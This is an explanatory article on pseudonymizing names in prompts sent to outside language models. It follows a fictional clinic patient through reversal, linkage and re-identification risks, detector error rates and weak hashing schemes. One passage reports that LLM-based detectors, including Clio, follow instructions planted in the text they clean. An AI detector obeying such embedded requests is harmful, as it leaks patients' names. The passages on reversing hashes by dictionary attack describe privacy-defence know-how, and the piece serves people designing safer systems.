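# Deterministic pseudonymization of prompts and the risk of linkage and re-identification

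## What pseudonymizing a prompt means and who can still read it

Pseudonymizing a prompt means replacing the names, numbers and other identifiers in it before it reaches a language model, an AI system that answers written requests. The prompt is the request together with any document the user pastes into it. Without pseudonymization, clinics, banks and law firms that use a model run by an outside company would send that company many identifiers of their patients, account holders and clients. One common method replaces each identifier with an invented string before sending the prompt and restores the identifier in the answer, so the model doesn't receive the original.

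The invented string is called a token, a term engineers also use in a separate sense for the word pieces that a model reads. A token may be a jumble of letters and digits, a numbered placeholder or a made-up name. A scheme is deterministic if the same identifier always becomes the same token within the token's scope, which may be one message, one conversation, one user or the whole organisation. If every name became "[NAME]", a model summarising a family dispute could not tell the mother from the daughter. Consistent tokens let the model, and anyone else who holds the text, follow who did what.

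Pseudonymized text can be linked to a named person only with extra information that somebody keeps separately, such as a table pairing tokens with names. Anonymization requires changing the data so much that nobody could identify anyone in it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The difference has legal consequences, and replacing names is usually not enough to anonymize a text, because other details can also identify people. A direct identifier, such as a full name, email address or patient number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as a birth date, postcode or job, does not single anyone out alone but can when combined with other details. Most replacement schemes start with direct identifiers, and many replace nothing else.

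### One patient, twelve prompts

Maria Keller is a fictional patient at a clinic. Over one summer, the clinic's staff write 12 prompts about her, in three conversations of four prompts each. A medical secretary has two of the conversations and a physician has the third. Every prompt mentions Keller by name.

| Conversation | Who writes it | What it is about | Quasi-identifiers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
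| A | Secretary | Referral to a neurologist for a numb hand | Birth date, job, village |
| B | Secretary | Appeal to the health insurer over a refused scan | Birth date |
| C | Physician | Change of dose for an antidepressant | None |

The secretary opens conversation A by typing this into the clinic's chat window:

> Write a referral letter for Maria Keller, born 14 March 1971, patient no. 4471-0926. She is the church organist in Lindenried and has had a numb left hand since a fall in May. Send a copy to m.keller@example.org.

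The text goes first to the gateway, the software that stands between the clinic's staff and the provider, the company that runs the model. The gateway searches the prompt for identifiers, finds three, gives each a token and records the pairs in a lookup table. The provider receives this:

> Write a referral letter for PERSON_7F3A, born 14 March 1971, patient no. ID_C209. She is the church organist in Lindenried and has had a numb left hand since a fall in May. Copy to EMAIL_51BE.

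The birth date, job and village remain in the prompt, partly because a neurologist will want to know the patient's age and that she works with her hands for a living, and partly because this gateway has no rule for jobs and villages.

The provider's model writes a letter about PERSON_7F3A and returns it. The gateway looks up the tokens in the answer and restores the originals, so the secretary reads a letter about Maria Keller. When she sends her second prompt, the chat software will often resend the first prompt and its answer, because many model interfaces do not carry the conversation over between requests. This is one reason to use the same token for a patient throughout a conversation, since otherwise the patient would appear under two labels in the text sent to the model.

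By now several copies exist. The provider may store the prompt and the answer for a time, and the clinic may keep its own log. If that log records what the secretary typed before the gateway replaced the names, or what she read after it restored them, it contains Maria Keller's name in plain text. The lookup table is another copy of the sensitive details, collected in one place.

### Reversal, linkage and re-identification

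If the clinic chooses the widest scope, Keller is PERSON_7F3A in all 12 prompts, whoever writes them. Such a scheme has three risks that need different remedies, but people who discuss its safety often treat them as one.

Reversal means recovering the original identifier from its token. An intruder who copies the lookup table can find the row for PERSON_7F3A and read "Maria Keller" beside it. Some tokens can be reversed even without the table. If anyone can compute the token from the name, an intruder can compute tokens for a long list of likely names and look for a match, which is called a dictionary attack. Neither method uses the rest of the prompt, so a log containing only the token would be just as vulnerable.

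Linkage means establishing that two records concern the same person, with or without knowing who that person is. A reader who has all three conversations but no lookup table still sees PERSON_7F3A in each. The reader learns that one woman has a numb hand, is in dispute with her insurer and takes an antidepressant, although neither employee put all of that into a prompt. The reader can learn this without reversing the pseudonym, and may not care about her name.

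Re-identification means establishing which real person a pseudonymized record concerns. Someone can do this by reversing the token or by reading the text around it. Somebody who grew up near Lindenried and reads only the first prompt of conversation A may well know who plays the organ in the church, and the birth date would confirm it. Even if the clinic used a fresh random string in every message and destroyed the lookup table each evening, this would still be possible, because the identifying details are in the rest of the prompt.

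The risks are worse in combination than alone. Conversation C is the most sensitive of the three, and only Keller's token connects it to her. It becomes a record about her by name once somebody recognises the organist in conversation A and finds the same token, PERSON_7F3A, in C. One descriptive sentence in one prompt then exposes the other eleven prompts. Narrowing the token's scope would prevent this particular link, because the physician's conversation would carry a different token from the secretary's. It would do less to separate A from B, which share a birth date, and would leave the organist as recognisable as before.

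### Who can read the stored text

A log reader is anyone who can read stored prompts. Log readers can be in very different positions, and the risk to Keller depends on what each one already knows.

| Reader | What reaches them | What they may already know |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Every pseudonymized prompt and answer from the clinic's account | Which clinic holds the account |
| The clinic's own log readers | The clinic's logs, perhaps the lookup table as well | The patient list, the appointment book, the neighbourhood |
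| Contractors | Conversations that the provider or the clinic passes on for review | Little about the clinic, plus whatever a web search turns up |
| Courts and the parties to a case | Whatever an order covers, often in bulk | Other documents in the case, with experts to search them |
| Trackers in a web page or app | Page addresses and titles, in some services prompts or screenshots | An identifier for the user's browser, device or account |
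| Intruders | Whatever they manage to copy | Data from earlier breaches |

The clinic's own staff are the readers most likely to recognise Keller, but they are easy to overlook when designing a scheme to keep names from an outside provider. A receptionist with access to the gateway's log could identify Keller using only the appointment book. The provider has far less information, but the account alone narrows PERSON_7F3A to the patients of one clinic before anyone reads the prompt.

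Most of the public evidence about outside readers concerns ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service. It covers consumer chats that OpenAI filtered itself, without their first passing through a user's own gateway. It is therefore good evidence about who ends up reading stored prompts and how well filtering works in practice, but it doesn't test deterministic tokens.

#### Contractors

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors may see whole conversations, but not usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before the prompts reach them, but acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

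Hiding the username removes one direct identifier. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reviewers can also see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which can reveal the person's earlier uses of the chatbot and hint at their location. In terms of the Keller example, the reviewer doesn't need a token to link conversations, because the summary already attaches information from earlier ones to the one under review.

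The filter is a model that OpenAI calls Privacy Filter. Constantin reports that OpenAI states on the model's page that it can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a second-hand summary of Cox's article, adds that OpenAI conceded the problem is greater in shorter sessions. A four-prompt conversation containing a patient number in the clinic's private format looks like the sort of text on which such a filter would make mistakes.

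Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin specifies that this applies to users who switch a setting on, and that Anthropic says it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini app carries a notice that humans review some saved chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. An organisation first needs to establish whether its contract with the provider permits human review. The OpenAI policy that Tech Times UK cites, under which chats may be used to improve models unless the user opts out, is about consumer content.

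#### Courts

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million user conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and accepted, as a first step, the 20 million that OpenAI proposed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew these at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024.

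OpenAI then resisted handing over the full set, and in November 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered it to do so. In a letter a week later, OpenAI (2025) told the court that de-identification was "technically complicated" and would take until the end of the month. It said that producing the logs before then would make the privacy risk drastically worse. Each log was a complete conversation, and in another filing, quoted in the news report *OpenAI slams court order*, OpenAI argued that a complete conversation is much more likely to expose private information than a single prompt with its answer, just as eavesdropping on a whole conversation reveals more than overhearing a few seconds of it. Linkage raises a similar concern, because a reader who knows that details belong together can combine them.

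The argument failed, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Wang had already rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, and Stein rejected the claim that production would invade users' privacy. Part of his reasoning appears in a later motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of publishers that includes the Times. He held that users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI and that OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business, so the privacy interest was weaker than in a wiretapping case OpenAI relied on.

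On 15 December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample to the publishers after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per log by Judge Wang's reckoning. At a hearing in January she called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, but the News Plaintiffs complain that it still masks their own names and web domains, which they need to search for. Their account comes from a request for sanctions and is one-sided, though the judge's remark is in the transcript. Redaction deletes a detail and pseudonymization replaces it with a token, but with either method, a filter strict enough to catch nearly every identifier also removes much of what the reader needs.

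The case shows how loosely people use these terms. Wang's *Order* describes the 20 million logs as "anonymized", while a direction to produce them, which the News Plaintiffs quote, uses "de-identified". A reader can't tell from either word whether someone could recognise a person from what the conversations say.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That number matches the combined size of two collections in the publishers' motion, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, which OpenAI had de-identified for its own evaluations. OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023, before the Times sued. A de-identified copy that a company makes for internal testing can therefore become evidence years later. The dispute over how OpenAI handled the logs continued,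 and OpenAI opposed the sanctions motion on 14 August, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on the copyright claims, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

A clinic like Keller's would probably not have had prompts in the sample of 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law, the sample excluded customers of ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Business versions and of the API, the interface through which a gateway would normally send its prompts. A provider's promise to delete prompts soon is less reassuring, because a court can suspend a deletion schedule that customers rely on. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" until further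 notice, though the two sides dispute whether OpenAI complied.

#### Trackers and intruders

Trackers are pieces of third-party code that websites and apps include for advertising and audience measurement. In 2026 Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, based mainly at the research institute IMDEA Networks, examined trackers in the websites of nine well-known chat services and their eight Android apps. Their paper, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, reports 44 third-party organisations and at least one advertising or tracking service in every chat service. Six websites and three apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to such parties, often together with a persistent user identifier. Some providers also left permanent links to conversations without access control, so a tracker that received the link could read the entire conversation. Some trackers started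 only after the user accepted non-essential cookies.

A persistent user identifier can link conversations much as a deterministic token does, but it is attached to the person typing. If the clinic's staff used one of these websites, a tracker could link the secretary's conversations A and B through her browser or account, even if Keller had a new token in every message. It could not link them to the physician's conversation C this way.

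Whether the tracker would also receive Keller's name depends on where the replacement takes place. If the gateway is a browser extension, the website may receive only the tokens, but the extension has to restore the name on the screen so the secretary can read it, and a screenshot taken then would show it. The clinic could instead build its own chat window and connect it to the provider's API. This would avoid the provider's website and the trackers that Oliveira and colleagues studied, but the window would still contain any third-party code the clinic's developers add.

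Intruders are the hardest readers to plan for, because no contract, filter or court order limits what they take. Pseudonymization still gives some protection if an intruder gets only the log, since Keller's name is missing and the intruder must infer it from the text or guess which name the token stands for. But if the clinic stores the lookup table on the same server as the log, under the same password, a single break-in exposes both, and the intruder can restore every name as easily as the gateway does.

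## Finding, replacing and restoring identifiers

The gateway at Maria Keller's clinic handles every request twice, once on the way to the provider and once when the answer comes back. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Detect the identifiers. In the secretary's first prompt these are "Maria Keller", "4471-0926" and "m.keller@example.org".
2. Bring different spellings to one form, so that "KELLER, Maria" and "Maria Keller" count as the same name.
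3. Choose a token, or take the existing one if the lookup table already holds the name.
4. Replace the identifier with its token throughout the text.
5. Send the result to the provider.
6. Restore the originals wherever their tokens appear in the answer.

*A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (Hou, Shang and colleagues, 2025) divides pseudonymization into only three components: detecting identifiers, generating replacements and replacing the identifiers. Restoring is the same replacement in reverse, and it needs no new detection because the lookup table already lists the tokens. The serious errors occur during detection, because any identifier the gateway misses leaves the clinic exactly as the secretary typed it.

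Most gateways need more than one kind of detector. Patterns find identifiers with a fixed shape, such as email addresses and card numbers. Trained recognisers label stretches of text as a person, place or organisation. A gateway can also ask a general language model to list the identifiers. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, ran patterns alone on synthetic British documents and found 91% of the structured numbers but none of the names. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared the methods on hospital nursing notes. Patterns found 26% of the identifiers, a recogniser trained on clinical notes 87%, a language model run locally 96%, and all three together 99%.

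Burkin's toolkit can also search a note for names and numbers already in the patient's record, although his test did not use this feature. It would be useful to a clinic, whose appointment system stores the correct spelling of Keller's name. The toolkit stops if any detector crashes. Otherwise a crash would look the same as finding no identifiers, and the gateway would send the names.

### Strings and people

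Deterministic pseudonymization always replaces the same string with the same token, but one person's name can appear as several strings. Unless the gateway first matches "Maria Keller", "M. Keller", "Mrs Keller" and the typing error "Maria Kellr", it replaces them with four different tokens, and a model processing the insurance appeal may treat them as four people.

The opposite error occurs if the clinic has two patients called Maria Keller. Both get the token PERSON_7F3A, and a model that summarises their notes together may put one woman's antidepressant in the other's letter. Anyone who joins the stored prompts by token will also treat the two women as one person.

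Ignoring capitals and extra spaces matches only the simplest variants of a name. "M. Keller" could be Maria or her husband Martin, and the gateway needs the surrounding text to decide. Beskorovainyi built an open program, pii-roundtrip, that compares surnames, first names, initials and gender. When a mention could refer to more than one person, the program gives it a separate token. This sometimes gives one person more than one token, but it avoids giving two people the same token, which seems the right preference for a clinic.

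The clinic could instead tie each token to the patient number, so that every mention matched to record 4471-0926 becomes PERSON_7F3A. This gives the two Maria Kellers different tokens whenever the prompt or the open patient file shows which one the secretary means. The method doesn't cover husbands, neighbours and neurologists, because they have no patient number.

### The case for consistency

The first argument for consistent tokens is that the model can't reliably tell who did what when every name is replaced with the same placeholder. OpenAI illustrates Privacy Filter with an email from Maya Chen to somebody called Jordan, in which both names become "[PRIVATE_PERSON]". The layout of a short email still shows who is writing to whom, but Keller's insurance appeal might mention the patient, her husband, the doctor who ordered the scan and the clerk who refused it, and a shared placeholder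 would not distinguish them.

Using the same placeholder for every name also makes the answer hard to restore. If the model's draft contains "[PRIVATE_PERSON]" six times, the gateway cannot reliably tell which of the four names belongs in each place. If each name has its own token, the gateway only has to look up the name for each token.

The third argument is that a patient should keep one label when the chat software resends earlier turns. *CAMP* (2026) describes a system for long conversations that replaces personal details only after enough kinds of them have accumulated. The system then rewrites the whole history, giving each value the same substitute throughout the session. The late start is a weakness because the provider has already received the earlier messages unaltered.

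All three arguments are good, but they apply only within a single conversation. They are not reasons for the clinic to use the same token for Keller in both the secretary's conversations and the physician's.

### Blanks, numbers, hash strings and invented names

| Token | How the secretary's request would begin | Can the model tell people apart? | Can the gateway restore the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
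| Blank | Write a referral letter for [NAME] | Only from context | Not reliably, once there are two people |
| Numbered placeholder | Write a referral letter for PERSON_1 | Yes | Yes, if the model copies the label |
| Hash string | Write a referral letter for 9b1e47c05d | Yes, but not whether it is a person or a place | Yes, if the model copies every character |
| Invented name | Write a referral letter for Anna Berger | Yes | Usually, but the model may shorten the name |

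The clinic's PERSON_7F3A combines the second and third kinds. "PERSON" indicates to the model that the token stands for a person, and "7F3A" distinguishes her from other people.

Invented names read most naturally, and they have a privacy advantage that researchers on medical records call "hiding in plain sight". If the gateway misses a real name, a reader cannot immediately tell it from the invented ones around it, whereas it would stand out among numbered placeholders. But a model may turn the invented name "Anna Berger" into "Ms Berger", and a gateway that searches only for the full name will leave the invented one in the finished letter. Because the text would look normal, the secretary could then send a neurologist a referral for somebody who doesn't exist.

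Choosing a suitable name is also difficult. *Fill-in-the-Blanks* tested small language models on filling gaps in news articles where names, jobs, dates and other details had been removed. RoBERTa, an older model that predicts missing words, produced an acceptable replacement about 30% of the time. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen did so 21% of the time in English and 16% in Swedish. RoBERTa sometimes gave two people the same name, and 30 of its 1,428 replacements were "Trump". Drawing from a prepared list of names avoids much of this, and CAMP does so with Faker, a software library that generates fictitious personal details. Hou and colleagues also tried drawing names at random from those they had detected in their test texts, but *Fill-in-the-Blanks* warns that this may leave a risk of re-identification.

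Restoring labels is comparatively easy, at least in English. Beskorovainyi had two small models write summaries and reply letters from synthetic documents with placeholders such as "[PERSON_1]". Across 760 answers to British documents, his program failed to restore only one placeholder it had issued. One model altered 63 placeholders, for instance by changing their brackets or capitals, but the program restored them all because it accepts small changes. The models also wrote 21 placeholders that the program had never issued, which cannot be restored from any table. In Russian, where a name's ending depends on its role in the sentence, the program restored only 94.6% of the name placeholders correctly, and most of the failures were surnames in the wrong form.

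*PromptGraph* (2026) describes a stricter rule. Its software restores a placeholder only if the label matches an entry in the local table and passes further checks, and it leaves altered or invented labels as they are. This leaves the secretary with more corrections to make than a tolerant program would, but it is less likely to put a patient's name where the model made up a label resembling hers.

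### What the answers lose

The early evidence comes from training models rather than prompting them. Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub (2023), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data*, replaced names in training texts and measured how well small models learned from the result. They scored news summaries by ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Training on original text gave 42.8, realistic names 41.9 and numbered placeholders 41.6. For sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the scores were 88.4, 88.1 and 87.7, in the same order. Realistic names did only slightly better than placeholders on both tasks, and whether a film review is positive seldom depends on who is in the film.

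Hou and colleagues tested prompts using 1,000 examples from each of six public test sets, with Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, in place of a provider's model. The middle column below shows the results of one of their methods, in which a recogniser found the names, a small local model suggested replacements and the software swapped them directly. The last column shows the results an organisation would get by keeping the original text on its own systems and using only the small model.

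| Task and measure | Large model, original text | Large model, replaced names | Small local model, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1, overlap with the right answer) | 79.1 | 75.7 | 58.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 84.3 | 83.0 | 69.9 |
| Very short news summaries (ROUGE-1) | 25.4 | 23.0 | 18.9 |
| Translation from German (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 12.2 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

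Replacement lowered performance slightly in the first two tasks and much more in translation, where wording matters most. Another method raised the translation score to 10.5. But these figures probably overstate how well the approach works, because the recogniser found only 65.7% of the people, places and organisations in the text. The large model received the other third unchanged, and a stricter detector would have removed more of that information.

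Serenari and Lee (2025), in *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services*, argue that a gateway shouldn't replace everything. If a user asks for the population of Chicago and the software changes the city to Los Angeles, the answer is useless. Their system, LOPSIDED, uses a small local model to replace only the details that do not affect the answer. On 866 real ChatGPT prompts, a judge model gave its restored answers an average score of 9.19, close to the 9.32 for unaltered prompts. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, scored 7.29 when it replaced details with numbered identifiers and restored the originals afterwards.

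Realistic names can't account for all of that gap, because the two systems differ in more than the form of the token. Human annotators had marked 748 of the 1,195 details in the prompts as relevant to the answer, including 228 of the 591 personal names. LOPSIDED aims to leave these in place, so part of its higher score comes from sending the provider more of the original. Serenari and Lee counted a privacy error only when a system failed to replace a detail that was not marked as relevant. This happened in 8% of cases for LOPSIDED and 3% for Hide-and-Seek, an earlier system that tries to replace everything. They also used only the first turn of each conversation, so the test doesn't measure whether a token stays consistent across turns.

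For Keller's referral letter, the choice between PERSON_7F3A and Anna Berger probably matters little. The model needs her age, job and symptoms, none of which depends on her name. Replacing Lindenried with another village would also do no harm, unless the secretary had asked for the nearest neurologist.

### What detectors miss

Researchers measure a detector by its recall, the share of real identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its findings that are real identifiers. At a gateway, imperfect recall lets some names reach the provider, and imperfect precision hides some ordinary words from the model.

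In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that anyone can download and that is small enough to run on a laptop. It marks eight kinds of detail, including private names, addresses, dates and account numbers. On a public set of synthetic texts in six languages, it reached 98% recall and 94% precision. The model's documentation (OpenAI, 2026) also reports harder tests, in which recall depended heavily on the surrounding words. The table shows recall on short English examples, such as when a phone number follows "This is my home landline number", comes before a similar phrase or stands alone.

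| Detail | Explanation before it | Explanation after it | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

A secretary in a hurry types "Keller 14.3.71 numb hand, referral pls", which looks more like the last column than the first. OpenAI also warns that the model may miss names that follow regional conventions, initials and field-specific identifiers, and it advises extra caution with medical, legal and financial text. The released model found 80% of the personal details in a synthetic set of medical and legal questions, and 96% after further training on a tenth of that set's training examples. A clinic that adopts the filter should therefore expect to train it on its own kind of text.

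Tests by others also found that detectors miss identifiers. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose detector found 97% of patients' names in hospital notes, 85% of caregivers' names and none of the 31 mentions of a profession. A detector that misses professions would leave "church organist" in Keller's prompt. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a detector built for clinical notes that found 88% of the identifiers in 1,381 notes from Stanford. The notes contained 7.4 identifiers on average, so it missed nearly one per note.

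Small error rates add up over a long text or log. If a detector finds each mention with probability r, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of n mentions is 1 − rⁿ. At 98% recall, and with one mention of Keller in each of her 12 prompts, that chance is about 22%. With three mentions in each prompt, it is 52%. In Beskorovainyi's measurements on British documents, Privacy Filter found 96% of the structured numbers and 84% of the names, addresses and organisations, but 81% of the documents still contained at least one complete value that it should have hidden. That figure falls to 33% without organisations, which the filter does not cover.

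Errors are not really independent, because some names are harder to recognise than others. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into short texts that would make sense whether it belonged to a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to find the personal details. GPT-5-mini found 99.6% of common American first names but only 86% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-5 found 72% of the ambiguous names, and 12% of those that resembled minerals. These cases are deliberately difficult, and human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a selection that the models often got wrong. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 found 92 to 93%, so newer models have closed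 much of the gap.

A clinic needs a detector that it can run itself. If the strongest model runs on a provider's servers, using it would mean sending the provider the names the clinic wants to hide. The small models in the same test found between 71 and 87% of the ambiguous names, and the one that found the most, Llama 3.1 8B, often reported names that were not there.

Pham and colleagues found that language models used as detectors may also follow instructions in the text they are supposed to clean. They tested Clio, which Anthropic uses to study its users' conversations through summaries that should contain no names. When the user's message included a request to keep a certain term intact even if it looked like a typing error, the share of summaries that contained the ambiguous name rose from 4% to 18%. Secretaries often write such requests, because patients complain when a letter misspells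 their names.

Broader detection also flags more text that does not identify anyone. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) reports that Presidio removed 39.6% of the medical terms that derive from a person's name. A gateway that turned "Parkinson's disease" into "PERSON_2's disease" would ruin a letter to a neurologist. Burkin's most thorough combination of detectors missed only 10 of 889 identifiers in nursing notes, but little more than half of what it flagged was an identifier. Leaving out the clinical recogniser raised precision to 83% and lowered recall from 98.9% to 96.5%. When he asked the language model to check its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

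### One missed name

In an ordinary redacted text, a missed name exposes that text. With deterministic tokens it can expose many others. Suppose the secretary ends conversation A by typing this:

> Shorten Maria Keller's letter to one page. The neurologist also wants to know when Keller last played the organ.

The gateway recognises the full name but misses the surname on its own, perhaps because "Keller" is also the German word for a cellar. The provider receives this:

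> Shorten PERSON_7F3A's letter to one page. The neurologist also wants to know when Keller last played the organ.

Anyone who reads the two sentences can see that PERSON_7F3A is Keller. If the clinic uses one token per patient everywhere, the reader can also attach that surname to the other 11 prompts, including the physician's four about the antidepressant, which the gateway processed without error. The reader needs neither the lookup table nor a dictionary attack, so a better method of computing tokens would not have helped. An email address can reveal almost as much if, for example, "m.keller" appears beside PERSON_7F3A.

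The exposure depends on the gateway detecting the name in one place and missing it in another. If it had missed every mention, Keller's name would have been visible, but no token would have linked it to other prompts. Such uneven detection is common. Most of the models that Pham and colleagues tested recognised at least 10% of the ambiguous names in some texts but not in others. Beskorovainyi found the same problem within single documents. GLiNER Guard, the best of the existing tools on his British set, masked a full name and then missed the signature or a short form with a title.

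His own program deals with this by searching a second time. Once it has found a name anywhere, it masks every form of that name in the document and in later messages of the same session. It left a complete value visible in 0.2% of the British documents, compared with 58% for GLiNER Guard. He developed it on documents from the same generator, so a clinic should expect a worse result on real letters, but the second search takes little computation and is designed to catch the error that exposed Keller.

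The gateway has to find and replace identifiers before it sends the prompt. If it misses Keller's surname, the clinic can correct the gateway the next morning and give her a new token, but the provider may still hold the old prompts, in which her surname appears next to PERSON_7F3A.

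## Making the token: plain hash, keyed hash, encryption or lookup table

Once the gateway has found Maria Keller's name, it can compute a token from the name or draw one at random and record the pair in a table. Computing the token is convenient in a large organisation because every server computes the same one without consulting a shared table. The danger is that an outsider may be able to do the same computation.

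### Guessing what a plain hash stands for

A plain hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a text that anyone can compute. As a formula:

t = H(x)

Here x is the identifier, H is a published hash function such as SHA-256, and t is the token. The same x always gives the same t, so the scheme is deterministic. A small change in x gives an entirely different t, so the gateway must convert each name to a standard spelling before hashing it.

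Cryptographers design hash functions to be one-way, meaning nobody knows a practical method of calculating x from t. But a log reader can still try to find x with a dictionary attack, hashing likely identifiers and looking for t among the results. The computation required depends on how many identifiers are plausible, so even a perfect hash function can't protect an identifier that comes from a small set.

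Ed Felten made this argument in April 2012 on the blog of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, where he was chief technologist. His example was the Social Security number, which has nine digits and so at most a billion possible values. Felten estimated that a laptop could hash all of them in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. An analyst who indexed the hashes in advance could look up any hashed number almost instantly. In July 2024 FTC staff repeated the warning and put the time at "a matter of seconds, not minutes". A note at the end of Felten's post explains that the sample hash in it was made from the words "my SSN", because he would never publish the hash of his real number.

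The table's times for each set of identifiers assume a billion hashes per second, a round figure that fits the FTC's "seconds". The clinic's 20,000 patients are invented. A MAC address is the hardware number that identifies a phone or laptop on a network.

| Set of identifiers | Possible values | Time to hash them all |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the clinic's patient list | 20,000 | 0.00002 seconds |
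| Taxi and driver numbers in New York | About 22 million | 0.02 seconds |
| Eight-digit patient numbers, such as 4471-0926 | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| Social Security numbers | 1 billion | 1 second |
| MAC addresses | 2⁴⁸, about 281 trillion | 3.3 days |

The last row overstates the work because manufacturers have been assigned only a small fraction of the possible MAC addresses. The first row assumes the reader has the patient list, as many of the clinic's staff do. An outsider could use a local telephone directory, or combine 5,000 common first names with 100,000 surnames to get 500 million candidates, which take half a second to test.

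Limniotis (2026), in the survey *Cryptographic Foundations of Pseudonymisation for Personal Data Protection*, counts email addresses, internet addresses and sequential customer numbers among the identifiers that are easy to guess. He would accept a plain hash only in some cases, for instance if an attacker neither knows nor can predict the pool of identifiers. The names of a clinic's patients are unlikely to meet that condition.

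### Shops, counselling and taxis

Organisations kept using plain hashes after Felten's post. Three well-documented American cases went wrong in different ways, and the first involved no guessing.

Nomi Technologies put sensors in shops to record the MAC addresses that customers' phones broadcast while searching for a wireless network, and hashed each address before storing it. According to *In the Matter of Nomi Technologies, Inc*, the FTC's 2015 complaint, Nomi collected information about nine million devices in this way between January and September 2013. The complaint points out that a hashed address is still a persistent identifier, because the same phone gets the same hash on every visit. Nomi needed this property to tell its clients what percentage of customers came back and how many had also visited another branch. The FTC charged Nomi with falsely promising that shoppers could opt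 out in the shops and falsely implying that they would be told when it was tracking them. It did not charge Nomi with hashing badly.

BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, which already held most of the originals. The FTC complaint alleges that BetterHelp uploaded lists of more than seven million visitors' and users' addresses in 2017 and 2018 so that Facebook could show advertisements to those people and others like them. Facebook matched more than four million of the addresses with its own accounts. It didn't have to guess, because it could hash its own users' addresses and compare the results. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew Facebook could do this and had hashed the addresses only to hide them from a bad actor in a security breach. Facebook thus learned which of its users had sought therapy. In March 2023, the FTC announced that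 BetterHelp had agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle the charges.

BetterHelp's case shows that a recipient with a list of real email addresses can match hashes to the addresses on it, however many addresses are possible. One reader of Felten's post had asked whether that number, along with the varying length of addresses, might make the hashes close to anonymous. If EMAIL_51BE were a plain hash of "m.keller@example.org", any company with Keller's address in its customer database could recognise her in the clinic's log. So could an intruder with a list of addresses from an earlier breach, which weakens the one protection BetterHelp's hashing was supposed to give.

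In the third case, New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission responded to a freedom of information request by releasing records of 173 million taxi trips made in 2013, including when and where each began and ended. The commission had replaced the driver's licence number and the taxi's medallion number with plain hashes computed with MD5, an old hash function. Route Fifty's *How a Software Engineer Deanonymized Data on 173 Million NYC Taxi Trips* (2014) dates the discovery of the flaw to June 2014.

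Vijay Pandurangan, the engineer, had read online that one driver seemed to be doing an implausible amount of business. He recognised that driver's token as the hash of the character "0". The entry was a data error, probably many trips recorded without a proper licence number, but Pandurangan could now tell how the commission had made all the other tokens. A licence number has six digits, or seven beginning with a 5, which gives about three million possibilities. Medallion numbers follow a few fixed patterns, which give about 19 million more. He hashed all 22 million in under two minutes and, using about ten computers, restored the numbers in the whole data set within an hour. Public lists connect licence numbers with drivers' names, so anyone could have calculated a driver's gross income or inferred where the driver lived.

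Pandurangan wrote that it is often essential for the same person to keep the same code, for example when an engineer studies how people use a search engine over time. He suggested either giving each number a random replacement and reusing it throughout the file, or encrypting each number with a secret key. He later added that other details in the records might still identify people, however well the commission had hidden the numbers.

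### Why a salt does not stop guessing

Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, blamed the taxi failure on a missing salt. A salt is extra data, usually a random string, that software mixes with the identifier before hashing:

t = H(s ‖ x)

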